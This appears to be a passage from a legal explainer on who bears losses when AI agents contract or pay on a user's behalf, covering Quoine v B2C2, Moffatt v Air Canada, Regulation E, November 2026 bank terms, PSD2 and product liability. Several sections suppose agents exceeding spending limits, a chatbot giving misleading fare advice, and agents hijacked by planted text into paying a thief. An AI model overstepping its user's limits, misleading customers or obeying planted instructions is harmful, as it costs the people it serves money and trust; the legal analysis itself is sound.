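This question was central to the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded there using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost entirely himself. Both companies were market-makers, meaning they kept offers to buy and sell open so that other customers could trade. By one estimate, Quoine did about 98% of the market-making on the exchange, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges.

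On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders for trades between the currencies ether and bitcoin. Over the next six days, the exchange's list of open orders shrank.

B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had given it a fallback price so that it would keep running if there were too few orders to work from. The fallback was to sell ether at 10 bitcoin each, when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

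The shortage of orders also caused Quoine's platform to flag two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate, the ether was worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

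Quoine's own terms described a completed order as "irreversible", so it argued that the trades were invalid because its customers had made a mistake. The majority of the court rejected this argument. Both sides' programs had done exactly what their programmers told them to, so nobody was mistaken about the terms. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but a false assumption about the circumstances does not undo a contract in the way that a mistake about its terms can.

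Even if there had been a relevant mistake, B2C2 had not known about it. The programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the software until the contracts were formed. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. But they overturned a separate finding that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2.

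One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He pointed out that B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority considered this email too late because it showed only what Boonen thought after the trades, but Mance thought it showed that anyone who saw the trades would recognise a fundamental error at once. Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades because nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

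The majority's approach is easier to defend when the parties are professional traders. They had chosen a system in which nobody reviewed each trade, and they could have bargained for a right to review them. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, part of a joint project with UNCITRAL, is meant to help companies make such arrangements. Ruth cannot negotiate the terms of a savings account, so it is less fair to say she should have asked for better ones.

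The majority also gave an example that bears on planted text, in which one person's lie leads a second person to accept an offer from a third, who knows nothing about the lie. They could not see how the lie would undo the contract. An innocent bank could cite this passage if a stranger's website had given Ruth's program a false interest rate. The passage would help the bank less if the website had taken control of the program, because Ruth would then be denying that she had accepted anything.

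### Applying Quoine to AI models

The model in Ruth's program, not a programmer, chose the one-year deposit, based on her instruction and the pages it visited, and it might choose differently next time. Even if its developers had set it up to give the same answer every time, they would not have had this deposit in mind, so a court would learn very little from examining what they knew. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to "have a mind of its own".

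The decision remains useful where only one side uses an AI model, because the court looks at what the party who wants to keep the contract knew. If Ruth's program fills in the bank's ordinary web form, a court can still ask what the people who designed the form knew, and whether they meant to exploit errors by AI agents. A bank that hid its withdrawal penalty where programs were likely to miss it would struggle to enforce the contract under the majority's test.

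Ruth might even do better than Quoine's customers. The majority said the traders had accepted what their programs did, at least within their "programmed parameters". A program that ignores a $5,000 limit has arguably gone outside those parameters. A program that misreads an interest rate has also not worked as intended, so a court could more readily find a real mistake about the terms.

The case is harder if the bank also uses an AI model to negotiate the rate and the penalty with Ruth's program. A court could extend *Quoine* by looking at what the model's operator knew instead of what its builder knew, since the majority already treated the operator's knowledge as relevant. It could examine the bank's instructions to its model and any warnings staff received before the contract. But if nobody was watching, the court would find only that nobody knew anything, and a company could protect itself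 by monitoring its model less.

Mance's test avoids that problem because it does not depend on what anyone actually knew at the time. It would cover a savings account that paid 340% interest because a model misplaced a decimal point. It would do little to help someone who paid 15% too much for a phone, since a reasonable seller would see nothing strange in the sale.

UNCITRAL's optional exception for unexpected actions also depends on what was reasonable. Gilbert + Tobin doubts that this standard will give clear answers, because with AI "the unexpected is to be expected". Courts have had little chance to choose between these approaches. In January 2026, Holder and McDonald wrote in *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* that English courts had not yet developed distinct principles for breaches of contract involving AI.

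### Moffatt v Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

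Moffatt bought two flights for a total of C$1,640.36 and applied for the discount within days. (The tribunal's calculation uses C$1,630.36.) An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". "A separate legal entity" was his summary of the argument, though later accounts often attribute the phrase to the airline. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another.

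Air Canada had therefore committed negligent misrepresentation, meaning that it had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate and that a customer had reasonably relied on them and lost money. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The Moffatt decision carries limited weight. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and Hedley (2024) called its analysis rather superficial in a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. The decision also leaves open whether a well-written disclaimer would have protected the airline, because Air Canada never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on.

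### From the airline's chatbot to the customer's agent

Ruth could not escape a contract by saying that her program was responsible for itself, any more than Air Canada could. But the tribunal's main reason fits her less well. Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website to answer customers and could correct what it told them, while Ruth uses a product that she did not build and cannot repair. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on customer-service chatbots, argues that apparent authority already makes businesses answer for their bots' promises. That argument works because the business itself presents the bot to the public, which Ruth does not do when her program logs in under her name.

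The type of claim matters too. Moffatt won because of a careless statement, whereas a bank enforcing a deposit would rely on a contract. The closer parallel would be a program that overstated Ruth's income on a loan application. To bring the same claim as Moffatt, the bank would have to show that Ruth owed it a duty of care and had been careless, perhaps by sending the form without reading it. Holder and McDonald think English law would probably attribute such a statement to the user, but they see a difficulty in saying she "made" a statement she knew nothing about.

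*Moffatt* could also help Ruth against a bank. Suppose the bank's chatbot tells her program that she can withdraw her money at any time, and the program opens the account because of that. The bank would be responsible for what its chatbot said, but it might object that Ruth never saw the statement and so could not have relied on it. It would be hard for the bank to argue this if it also wanted to hold her to terms that only her program had read.

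## Who bears the loss when an AI agent moves money its user did not intend?

In the United States, a user who gave an AI agent her bank login will probably bear the loss if the agent pays too much or pays the wrong company. If a thief steals the login from the agent and takes her money, her bank should bear nearly all of the loss. In November 2026 Citi rewrote its terms to put both kinds of loss on the customer, and other large banks made similar changes. Federal law probably prevents a bank from shifting the loss to the customer when a thief made the payment.

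Contract law determines what Ruth owes a shop or a new bank after her agent has agreed to something. Payments law determines whether her own bank must put money back into her account. Suppose she tells her agent to pay her $120 electricity bill, and it sends $3,000 from her checking account to a company with a similar name. The company has since collapsed and cannot repay her. (If the money had gone to her real supplier, she could have asked for the extra $2,880 back.)

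### What counts as an unauthorised transfer

The main US rule is Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now maintains the regulation. It covers debit card purchases and, according to the Federal Reserve's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E* (2010), most online bill payments.

Its protection depends on whether a transfer was "unauthorized". The definition, in the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, has three conditions:

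1. A person other than the consumer initiated the transfer.
2. That person had no actual authority to initiate it.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.

Ruth gave permission to pay one company $120 and got nothing for her $3,000, which seems to support her case. But the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" the access device, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. An access device is a card, code or other means of starting a transfer. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) expressly includes a username and password.

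The official comments apply this exclusion to someone who exceeds the authority given. If a consumer gives an access device to a family member or co-worker who then transfers more than the consumer allowed, the consumer is "fully liable" until she notifies the bank. If Ruth had given her nephew her password to pay the $120 bill and he had sent $3,000, the bank would not have to reimburse her for any of the loss.

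This is harsher than the ordinary rule on actual authority, under which the nephew had no power to send the extra money. The result is closer to apparent authority, except that the bank only has to show that Ruth gave him the login, not that he appeared to have permission. A practical reason is that the bank cannot see a private limit she sets.

A consumer does not "furnish" a device that someone obtains from her through fraud or robbery, and the comments treat a transfer by that person as unauthorised. In *Ognibene v Citibank* (1981), a man pretending to report a faulty cash machine watched a customer enter his code and then borrowed the customer's card. A New York court held that the customer had not furnished the code, so the bank had to refund the withdrawals. Ruth's position is weaker because she knowingly gave her agent everything it needed to log in.

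Regulation E does not cover business accounts or transfers over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for wire transfers. A bank usually does not have to refund an unauthorized wire if it followed a reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to. Ruth could therefore lose her protection against a thief just because the thief used a wire transfer.

### How much a customer can lose

When a transfer is unauthorised, the customer's share depends on how quickly she reports the problem:

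| When she reports it | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the access device was lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | No fixed limit on transfers made after the 60 days, in addition to the amounts above |

For the higher amounts, the bank must also prove that an earlier report would have prevented the later transfers. Suppose a thief takes $3,000 on Monday and Ruth discovers the theft that day. If she tells the bank by the end of Wednesday, she loses $50 and the bank loses $2,950. If the thief takes another $1,000 on Friday and she doesn't tell the bank until the following week, she loses $500 and the bank loses $3,500. If she waits that long but the thief takes nothing more, she still loses only $50.

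Carelessness doesn't change these limits. Under the official comments, a customer who writes her PIN on her debit card is still protected if a thief uses the card. So if a transfer was unauthorised and Ruth reported it in time, her bank cannot charge her more than $50, even if she chose an insecure AI agent.

The Act also puts the burden of proof on the bank, which can hold a customer liable only if it proves that the transfer was authorised or that it has met the conditions for charging her part of an unauthorised one. This could matter a great deal when an AI agent has the login. Panellists at a banking conference in November 2026 discussed the problem that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). If a thief and the agent both used Ruth's password, and the bank can't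 tell which of them sent the $3,000, the bank should lose.

The bank normally has 10 business days to investigate her complaint. It can take up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money, though it may hold back $50. She can also complain that the transfer was "incorrect", but that would not help much because the bank sent exactly the amount it was told to send.

### If the agent oversteps

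The comment on exceeding authority refers to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a natural person or an organisation. Ruth's software is neither. The company that provides it is an organisation, but may not have received her login or made the payment. A court could plausibly apply the rule in three ways.

It could treat the software as Ruth's tool. Ruth would then have initiated the transfer herself, so the transfer would not meet the first condition for being unauthorised. She would bear the $3,000 loss even though the software is not a person and the "furnished" exclusion does not apply to it.

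A court could instead decide that the provider initiated the transfer with a login that Ruth had furnished. This is easiest to argue if she typed her password into the provider's website and the provider's servers then used it. The provider would be in the same position as the nephew, and she would again bear the loss.

Ruth's case is strongest if the provider initiated the transfer and she never furnished it with her login, but it is hard to show both. If the agent runs on her laptop and keeps her password there, she has a good argument that the provider never received the password, but a weaker one that the provider made the payment. If the provider runs everything on its own servers, the reverse is true. She also cannot easily argue that the software is a person when it initiates a payment but not when it receives a password, because both parts of the definition use the word "person".

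The table applies these readings to the $3,000 payment. The last row assumes that Ruth reports the theft within two business days.

| What happened | The software is Ruth's tool | The provider paid with a login she gave it | The provider paid with a login she never gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent overstepped | Ruth loses $3,000 | Ruth loses $3,000 | Ruth loses at most $50 |
| The agent overstepped after she told the bank to stop accepting its payments | Uncertain | The bank loses $3,000 | The bank loses $3,000 |
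| A thief used the login | Ruth loses at most $50 | Ruth loses at most $50 | Ruth loses at most $50 |

The choice between the first two readings therefore matters only after Ruth tells her bank to stop, when it could decide the case. If the provider counts as a person, her notice ends its authority and the bank bears any later loss. If the software is only her tool, there is no other "person" whose authority she can end. A court would probably try to protect her anyway, since she had warned the bank, but it would have to go beyond the words of the exclusion.

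Regulation E requires notice to the bank under either reading, so telling the agent to stop isn't enough. Notice given outside business hours still counts. Ruth should also change her password, which would stop most agents that log in with it.

The position differs when the bank supplies the agent. Under Regulation E, a transfer that the bank initiates is not "unauthorized", but the comments say that a customer is not liable for erroneous transfers by a bank's employee. A chatbot is not an employee, but the bank would have difficulty arguing that a mistake by its own software should cost the customer more than a cashier's mistake.

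### If a thief takes the login from the agent

Suppose instead that a hacker breaks into the agent's memory, copies Ruth's password and sends himself $3,000. He is a person, he had no authority, and Ruth did not give him the password, so the transfer should count as unauthorised whether or not the software or its provider is also a person.

The thief got Ruth's password from the agent, and the bank could point out that the comment on fraud and robbery covers someone who obtained the device "from the consumer". This difference should not matter, because the comment gives examples of unauthorised transfers and does not replace the general definition. The exclusion applies only to a person whom the consumer furnished with the device, and Ruth gave her password to the agent, not to the thief.

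Instructions hidden in text that an agent reads are a harder case because the thief never needs to learn the password. If the instructions make the agent send the thief $3,000, the account holder would argue that the thief initiated the payment by taking control of her software. The bank would argue that the agent initiated it and was merely deceived, as a customer might be.

US law has long treated a transfer as unauthorised if a thief tricks someone into revealing her password and then uses it. But if he tricks her into sending the money herself, banks generally treat the transfer as authorised. A transfer by a hijacked agent has features of both. As with contracts, Ruth has a better argument that the transfer was unauthorised if the text contained new instructions for the agent than if it contained only a false account number.

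### If the payment was by credit card

Credit cards fall under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, which Regulation Z implements. A cardholder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use, however late she reports it. If a thief used Ruth's card details to spend $3,000, she would lose no more than $50, and many card issuers promise to waive even that.

The credit card rule is no more generous if a cardholder's agent overspends. Use of a card is unauthorised only if the person using it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and the official comments treat a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given in almost the same way as Regulation E does. In *Martin v American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged several thousand dollars. An Alabama appeals court held the cardholder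 responsible for all of it, although he had also written to American Express asking it to limit the charges.

Ruth would still prefer to have used a credit card, because the money would not have left her bank account and she could usually withhold a disputed amount while the issuer investigated. She might also be able to dispute the charge if the merchant charged the wrong amount or failed to deliver what it sold. But if the merchant accepted the $3,000 that her agent offered, the merchant made no mistake, and she might have to rely on its refund policy.

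### What the banks changed in November 2026

Citi's new terms go the furthest. They apply to any third-party software that acts for a customer, whether independently or only on command, according to the Korean news article *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). Once a customer gives an agent her login, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by her. She is responsible if it misreads her instructions, does something she did not intend or exceeds its permission, except where applicable law provides otherwise. Citi accepts no duty to check the agent's actions against her instructions.

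Under the terms, if the agent's copy of the login reaches other people or agents, Citi also treats their actions as authorised by the customer. Applied literally, this would make Ruth liable for the full $3,000 that a hacker stole, instead of $50.

Wells Fargo's summary of its updated terms, which took effect on 24 November, tells customers that requests from third-party AI tools "may be treated as if they came directly from you" (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). The agreement itself is firmer. Under its new Section 15, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, an agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The customer must keep the agent within its authority and ensure her instructions are accurate. The bank does not review what the agent does, even if someone has manipulated the agent with planted text.

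Section 15 is less clear about stolen logins. The wording that Faisal quotes covers transactions "submitted by an AI Agent". A hacker who copies Ruth's password and logs in himself has not submitted anything through her agent, so she could argue that this part of the clause does not apply.

The most unusual part requires customers to revoke an agent's authority in time, keep evidence that they did so and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible until the bank receives notice. *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish report on the changes, relays a question from Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information company Wolters Kluwer. She asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop, but it carries on. Under Regulation E, the answer should depend on whether the customer told the bank, not on how well they documented their instruction to the agent.

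The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's agreement already treated transactions by a customer's human representatives as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend". The November changes apply much the same approach to software, although a customer can choose a trustworthy relative more easily than she can judge how an AI model will behave.

PNC changed its terms on 18 November, and Citizens emailed its customers that week. Both hold customers responsible for what a third-party agent does, including its mistakes and overreach. Citi's provision on leaked logins is more explicit than anything 송 reports from PNC or Citizens. JPMorgan Chase acted earlier, on 27 October. Its terms prohibit third parties from using a customer's login and make a customer who allows it responsible for all losses, even if the agent does something the customer did not intend.

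### Why the banks want the customer to pay

Citi told reporters that it wanted to help customers understand the risks of sharing their logins and to clarify who was responsible for an agent's activity. Wells Fargo says it has its evidence rule because customers can grant and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see them do it. Bank of America has limited agents' access while it works out who should be liable for payments that agents authorise. Albu reports that the bank also wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

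Making the bank refund every mistake by a customer's agent raises reasonable concerns. The bank did not choose the agent and may know nothing about its design. Careless agent providers would have less reason to improve their products, and other customers might end up paying through higher fees.

The banks also have a commercial reason to discourage outside agents. Software that moves savings to the account with the best rate would make it harder for them to keep low-interest deposits. Colliander notes that the banks are building their own AI assistants, and that Citi's new terms do not apply to Citi's agents. The banks' concerns about fraud can still be sincere, but these commercial interests make the choice of who bears the loss look less neutral.

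The terms may matter little to most customers for now. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Wired that most people do not know what agents are, let alone use them. She still thought it sensible for banks to act early.

### Can the terms override Regulation E?

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act prohibits any agreement, including a bank's terms, that waives a consumer's rights under the Act. Under the official comments, no agreement may make a consumer bear more of the loss from an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows.

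In guidance published in 2021, the CFPB applied this to a very similar clause, in a bank agreement that removed Regulation E's limits on liability for customers who had shared their account information with a third party. It concluded that the bank could not rely on that agreement to decide whether a transfer was unauthorised. A court does not have to follow this guidance, but the CFPB was applying the words of the Act, which would bind the court.

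Citi could reply that its terms don't waive any rights, because a customer who shares her login agrees in advance to authorise whatever anyone does with it, so no transfer is unauthorised. This argument has no obvious limit. A bank could write into its terms that anyone who knows a customer's password has her permission to use it, and a law meant to protect people from stolen passwords would then protect nobody. Actual authority has to come from something Ruth communicated to the person who made the transfer, and she communicated nothing to the hacker.

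The terms are more likely to be enforceable when the agent itself oversteps. Regulation E probably makes Ruth bear that loss already, so there may be no right for the terms to waive. A white paper by the Consumer Bankers Association and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, described in Evotek's *AI Shopping Bots*, says that the limits on consumer liability may not extend to mistakes made by AI agents. In this case, the banks' new wording mainly warns customers about a risk they already bore.

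Wells Fargo's evidence rule falls between these two cases. Under Regulation E, a customer ends a person's authority by notifying the bank, and she does not have to prove that she also notified that person. The bank could ask Ruth for evidence to help its investigation, but it probably could not refuse a refund solely because she had failed to keep that evidence.

Citi's terms on overreach make an exception for applicable law, and Wells Fargo's liability provisions are "subject to applicable law or regulation". These exceptions may keep the clauses valid, but a customer can't learn her rights from them. If Ruth reads that she is responsible for everything done with her login, she may never report a theft that the bank would have had to refund.

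According to Colliander, no court or regulator had decided by late November whether an AI agent counts as someone the customer has given access to. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect litigation. A clear precedent may take some time, partly because Wells Fargo's customers agree to settle most disputes by private arbitration and give up the right to bring class actions.

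### The response from regulators

Public authorities began to take an interest in December. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were looking at banks' liability policies. The next day, its *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers.

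An unfairness inquiry could cover more than a dispute over Regulation E. A clause that has no legal effect against a customer whose login was stolen may still mislead her into thinking she has no claim. The CFPB warned in 2024 that unenforceable contract terms could deceive consumers, and that adding "subject to applicable law" would not necessarily fix the problem. It withdrew that warning in 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

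PYMNTS's *California Moves Into Federal Consumer Protection Void Under Chopra* (2026) describes California's efforts to fill the gap as federal oversight declines, with Rohit Chopra, a former CFPB director, in a leading role. The state's power over national banks is limited because federal regulators supervise them. But in *Cuomo v Clearing House Association* (2009), the US Supreme Court confirmed that a state can sue national banks to enforce valid state laws. The arbitration clauses in customers' agreements would not prevent the state from bringing its own case.

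An investigation would probably do more about leaked logins than about overreach. California could argue that Citi's clause misstates the protection customers already have against thieves. Protecting Ruth from her own agent's $3,000 mistake would require a different legal argument, or a change to the federal rule by the CFPB or Congress. In June 2026, Representative Bill Foster said he worried about whether there was enough legal certainty for when an agent's payment "goes off the rails", according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

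### The EU and UK rules

The European Union relies more on checking each payment before it leaves the account. Its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) still applies, although EU lawmakers agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace most of it. Under PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented in the form she agreed with her bank.

PSD2 has no equivalent of the US exclusion for transfers made by a person to whom the customer "furnished" her login. If Ruth lived in France and never consented to a €3,000 payment, the bank would normally have to refund it by the end of the next business day. If someone had misused her login, she could bear up to €50 of the loss. But she would bear all of it if she had breached her duty to keep her login details safe, deliberately or through gross negligence. The dispute would then be about whether giving her login to an AI agent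 was grossly negligent, rather than whether she had "furnished" it.

Banks must also use strong customer authentication for most online payments. This means checking at least two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone) and something she is (such as her fingerprint). The approval must be tied to the exact amount and payee. Ruth's phone would therefore show €3,000 and the wrong company's name before the money left her account. Approving the payment without reading those details would probably still count as consent.

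Some payments are exempt from strong authentication, including certain small payments and payments to recipients the customer has marked as trusted. If the bank does not require strong authentication, the customer bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently. This gives the bank a reason to ask for the customer's approval when an agent makes an unusual payment.

The safeguard fails if the agent can also approve the payment, as it might if it controls Ruth's phone or reads the codes in her text messages. The bank's records would show a properly authenticated payment, but under PSD2 such records are not always enough to prove that the customer authorised it. The bank could still claim that Ruth was grossly negligent in giving an agent both her password and her codes.

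A provider can avoid using the customer's password by becoming a licensed payment initiation service, which PSD2 allows to start payments from accounts at other firms. If such a payment is unauthorised, the customer's bank refunds her first. If the provider was responsible, it must then compensate the bank. The customer therefore does not have to find out which company caused the problem before she gets her money back.

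The UK kept very similar rules when it left the EU, with a limit of £35 instead of €50. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, has sometimes used apparent authority to hold customers responsible for payments made by people they gave their cards and PINs to. It could apply the same reasoning to an AI agent, so a British customer might not be much better protected than an American one if her agent overstepped.

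Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to refund most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. This requirement goes well beyond Regulation E, but it was designed for human victims. If Ruth's agent followed a planted instruction that she never saw, her bank might dispute whether anyone had deceived her. If the agent sent £3,000 to the wrong company through its own error, the scheme would not help her because no fraudster was involved.

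## Can the maker of an AI agent be liable, or the agent itself?

The company that makes or runs an AI agent can be liable for harm the agent causes, but a user who has only lost money will often struggle to win a claim. The law gives more help to people who are injured or whose property is damaged, and makers' terms of service usually limit what customers can recover. The agent itself cannot be liable today, because it is not a legal person. Some scholars would change this by placing AI agents inside registered companies with assets of their own.

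Under Regulation E, Ruth probably bears the loss of the $3,000 her agent sent to the wrong company, so she considers suing the agent's maker.

### Claims under ordinary law

Ruth has four main options under US law, though the details vary by state:

| Claim | What she must prove | How the maker's terms may limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The maker broke a promise, which caused her loss | They may promise very little and cap the damages |
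| Negligence | The maker owed her a duty of care and caused her loss by being careless | They may exclude liability for ordinary carelessness, but often not for gross negligence |
| Product liability | The agent is a product, and a defect in it caused a kind of harm that the law covers | They usually have little effect if someone was injured |
| Misrepresentation | The maker made a false statement, at least carelessly, and she lost money by reasonably relying on it | They may contradict the statement, which makes it harder to show that she relied on it reasonably |

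The most obvious claim is for breach of contract, but software companies commonly supply their products "as is". If Ruth pays $20 a month and the terms cap damages at a year's fees, she can recover at most $240. She would have a better case if the maker had specifically promised that the agent would never pay a new company without asking her.

US courts generally do not allow product liability claims for purely financial loss, and they often reject negligence claims for it too, especially when the two sides have a contract. Ruth's $3,000 payment is a purely financial loss. If the agent had instead turned off her heating and her pipes had frozen, she could claim for the damage to her house. For a product liability claim, she might also have to persuade the court that software is a product, which US courts have disagreed about.

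If Ruth gets past these obstacles, the court will look at how the maker designed the agent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, favour the test for defective design, which weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. A screen asking Ruth to approve any payment to a new company would have taken her a few seconds and probably saved her $3,000, so its absence would be good evidence of a defect. Ayres and Balkin argue that designers of programs that make defamatory statements should choose training material carefully, test for risks, keep their systems up to date and warn users, though a warning would not excuse a careless design. The same duties would make sense for software that handles money.

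Misrepresentation can cover purely financial loss, as it did in *Moffatt v Air Canada*. Ruth would need to point to a definite false statement, such as a claim on the maker's website that the agent checks every payee's bank details. A slogan like "The smartest way to pay your bills" would be too vague.

The maker's terms do not limit a claim by an outsider who never accepted them. Suppose the agent overstates Ruth's income on a loan application and the bank loses money. The bank is not bound by the terms. But it has no contract with the maker, so it would have to show that the maker owed it a duty to prevent a financial loss.

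It may also have to choose among the companies behind the agent. Ayres and Balkin would base each company's duty on its part in the process. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, suggests looking at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The first factor points to the company that designed the loan application feature. The second should not decide the matter alone, because it could point to the richest company even if that company had little to do with the error.

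### California's ban on blaming the AI

A maker might respond to any of these claims by arguing that the AI agent acted on its own. California has barred that defence since 1 January 2026, when AB 316 took effect, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Ruth's agent clearly meets the law's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their input how to produce outputs (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

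The law removes a defence but does not create a new claim. Ruth would still have to prove, for example, that the maker was careless. The maker could argue that it did not cause the loss, that the loss was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly to blame, such as Ruth if her instruction was unclear. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025), the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defences and evidence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the state's labour federation among the bill's supporters, and the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

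The hardest cases will probably concern foreseeability. A maker cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, and the same evidence may support both arguments. A court could deal with this by asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. If an agent paid the wrong company, for example, the court would ask whether the maker could have foreseen that kind of mistake, even if it could not have predicted which company would be paid.

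The law also applies to people who use AI. If the bank sued Ruth over the false income figure, she could not defend herself by saying that her agent had acted autonomously.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. It expressly covers software, paid or unpaid, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, and the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) sets out the change, which brings in products first marketed on the 9th.

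If Ruth lived in France and bought an agent after that date, the maker could not use its terms to exclude or limit its liability under the directive. If the maker was outside the EU, she could also claim against the company that imported the agent or the maker's authorised representative in the EU.

Ruth would still have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. For software, the court must consider factors such as cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to keep learning after its release. If Ruth presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court could order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker failed to do so, the court would presume that the agent was defective. The court would also presume this if the technology made proof excessively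 difficult and Ruth had shown that a defect was likely. The maker could try to rebut either presumption.

The directive is clearer about planted text than the US rules on contracts and payments are. If a defect in the agent and a stranger's act together cause the damage, the stranger's act does not reduce the maker's liability, though Ruth's own fault might. The maker has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but this would be hard to argue for planted text, a well-known weakness of AI agents.

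However, Ruth could not use the directive to recover €3,000 that her agent had sent to the wrong company. Article 6 covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, not purely financial loss. If the agent had deleted her household tax records, she could claim the cost of paying an accountant to reconstruct them, unless she used the records for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim for their own damage, so the bank could not recover its loss on the loan.

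The new rules are therefore least useful for the losses that agents are most likely to cause when dealing with banks and shops. National contract and negligence law, which the directive leaves in place, still governs those losses.

### Should the law treat AI agents like staff?

An employer is liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Kolt cites articles by Anat Lior and Mihailis Diamantis that extend this idea to AI. Ayres and Balkin similarly argue that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". If a clerk at an accountancy firm carelessly emails a client's tax file to a stranger, the firm is liable, and it should not escape that liability by giving the clerk's job to software.

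The comparison suits the accountancy firm better than it suits Ruth. The firm profits from the work, can test the software and can insure itself, while Ruth is using a consumer product that she can barely supervise. When outsiders are harmed, it may make more sense to treat the maker as the employer. Kolt suggests a rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents, based on a principal's existing liability for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising a legal agent.

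Another difficulty is that an employer's liability traditionally depends on its control over the worker. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver's warning that if the same rule applied to AI programs, their operators could avoid liability by controlling them less. Lawmakers could prevent this by making liability depend on who put the agent to work, regardless of how closely they supervised it.

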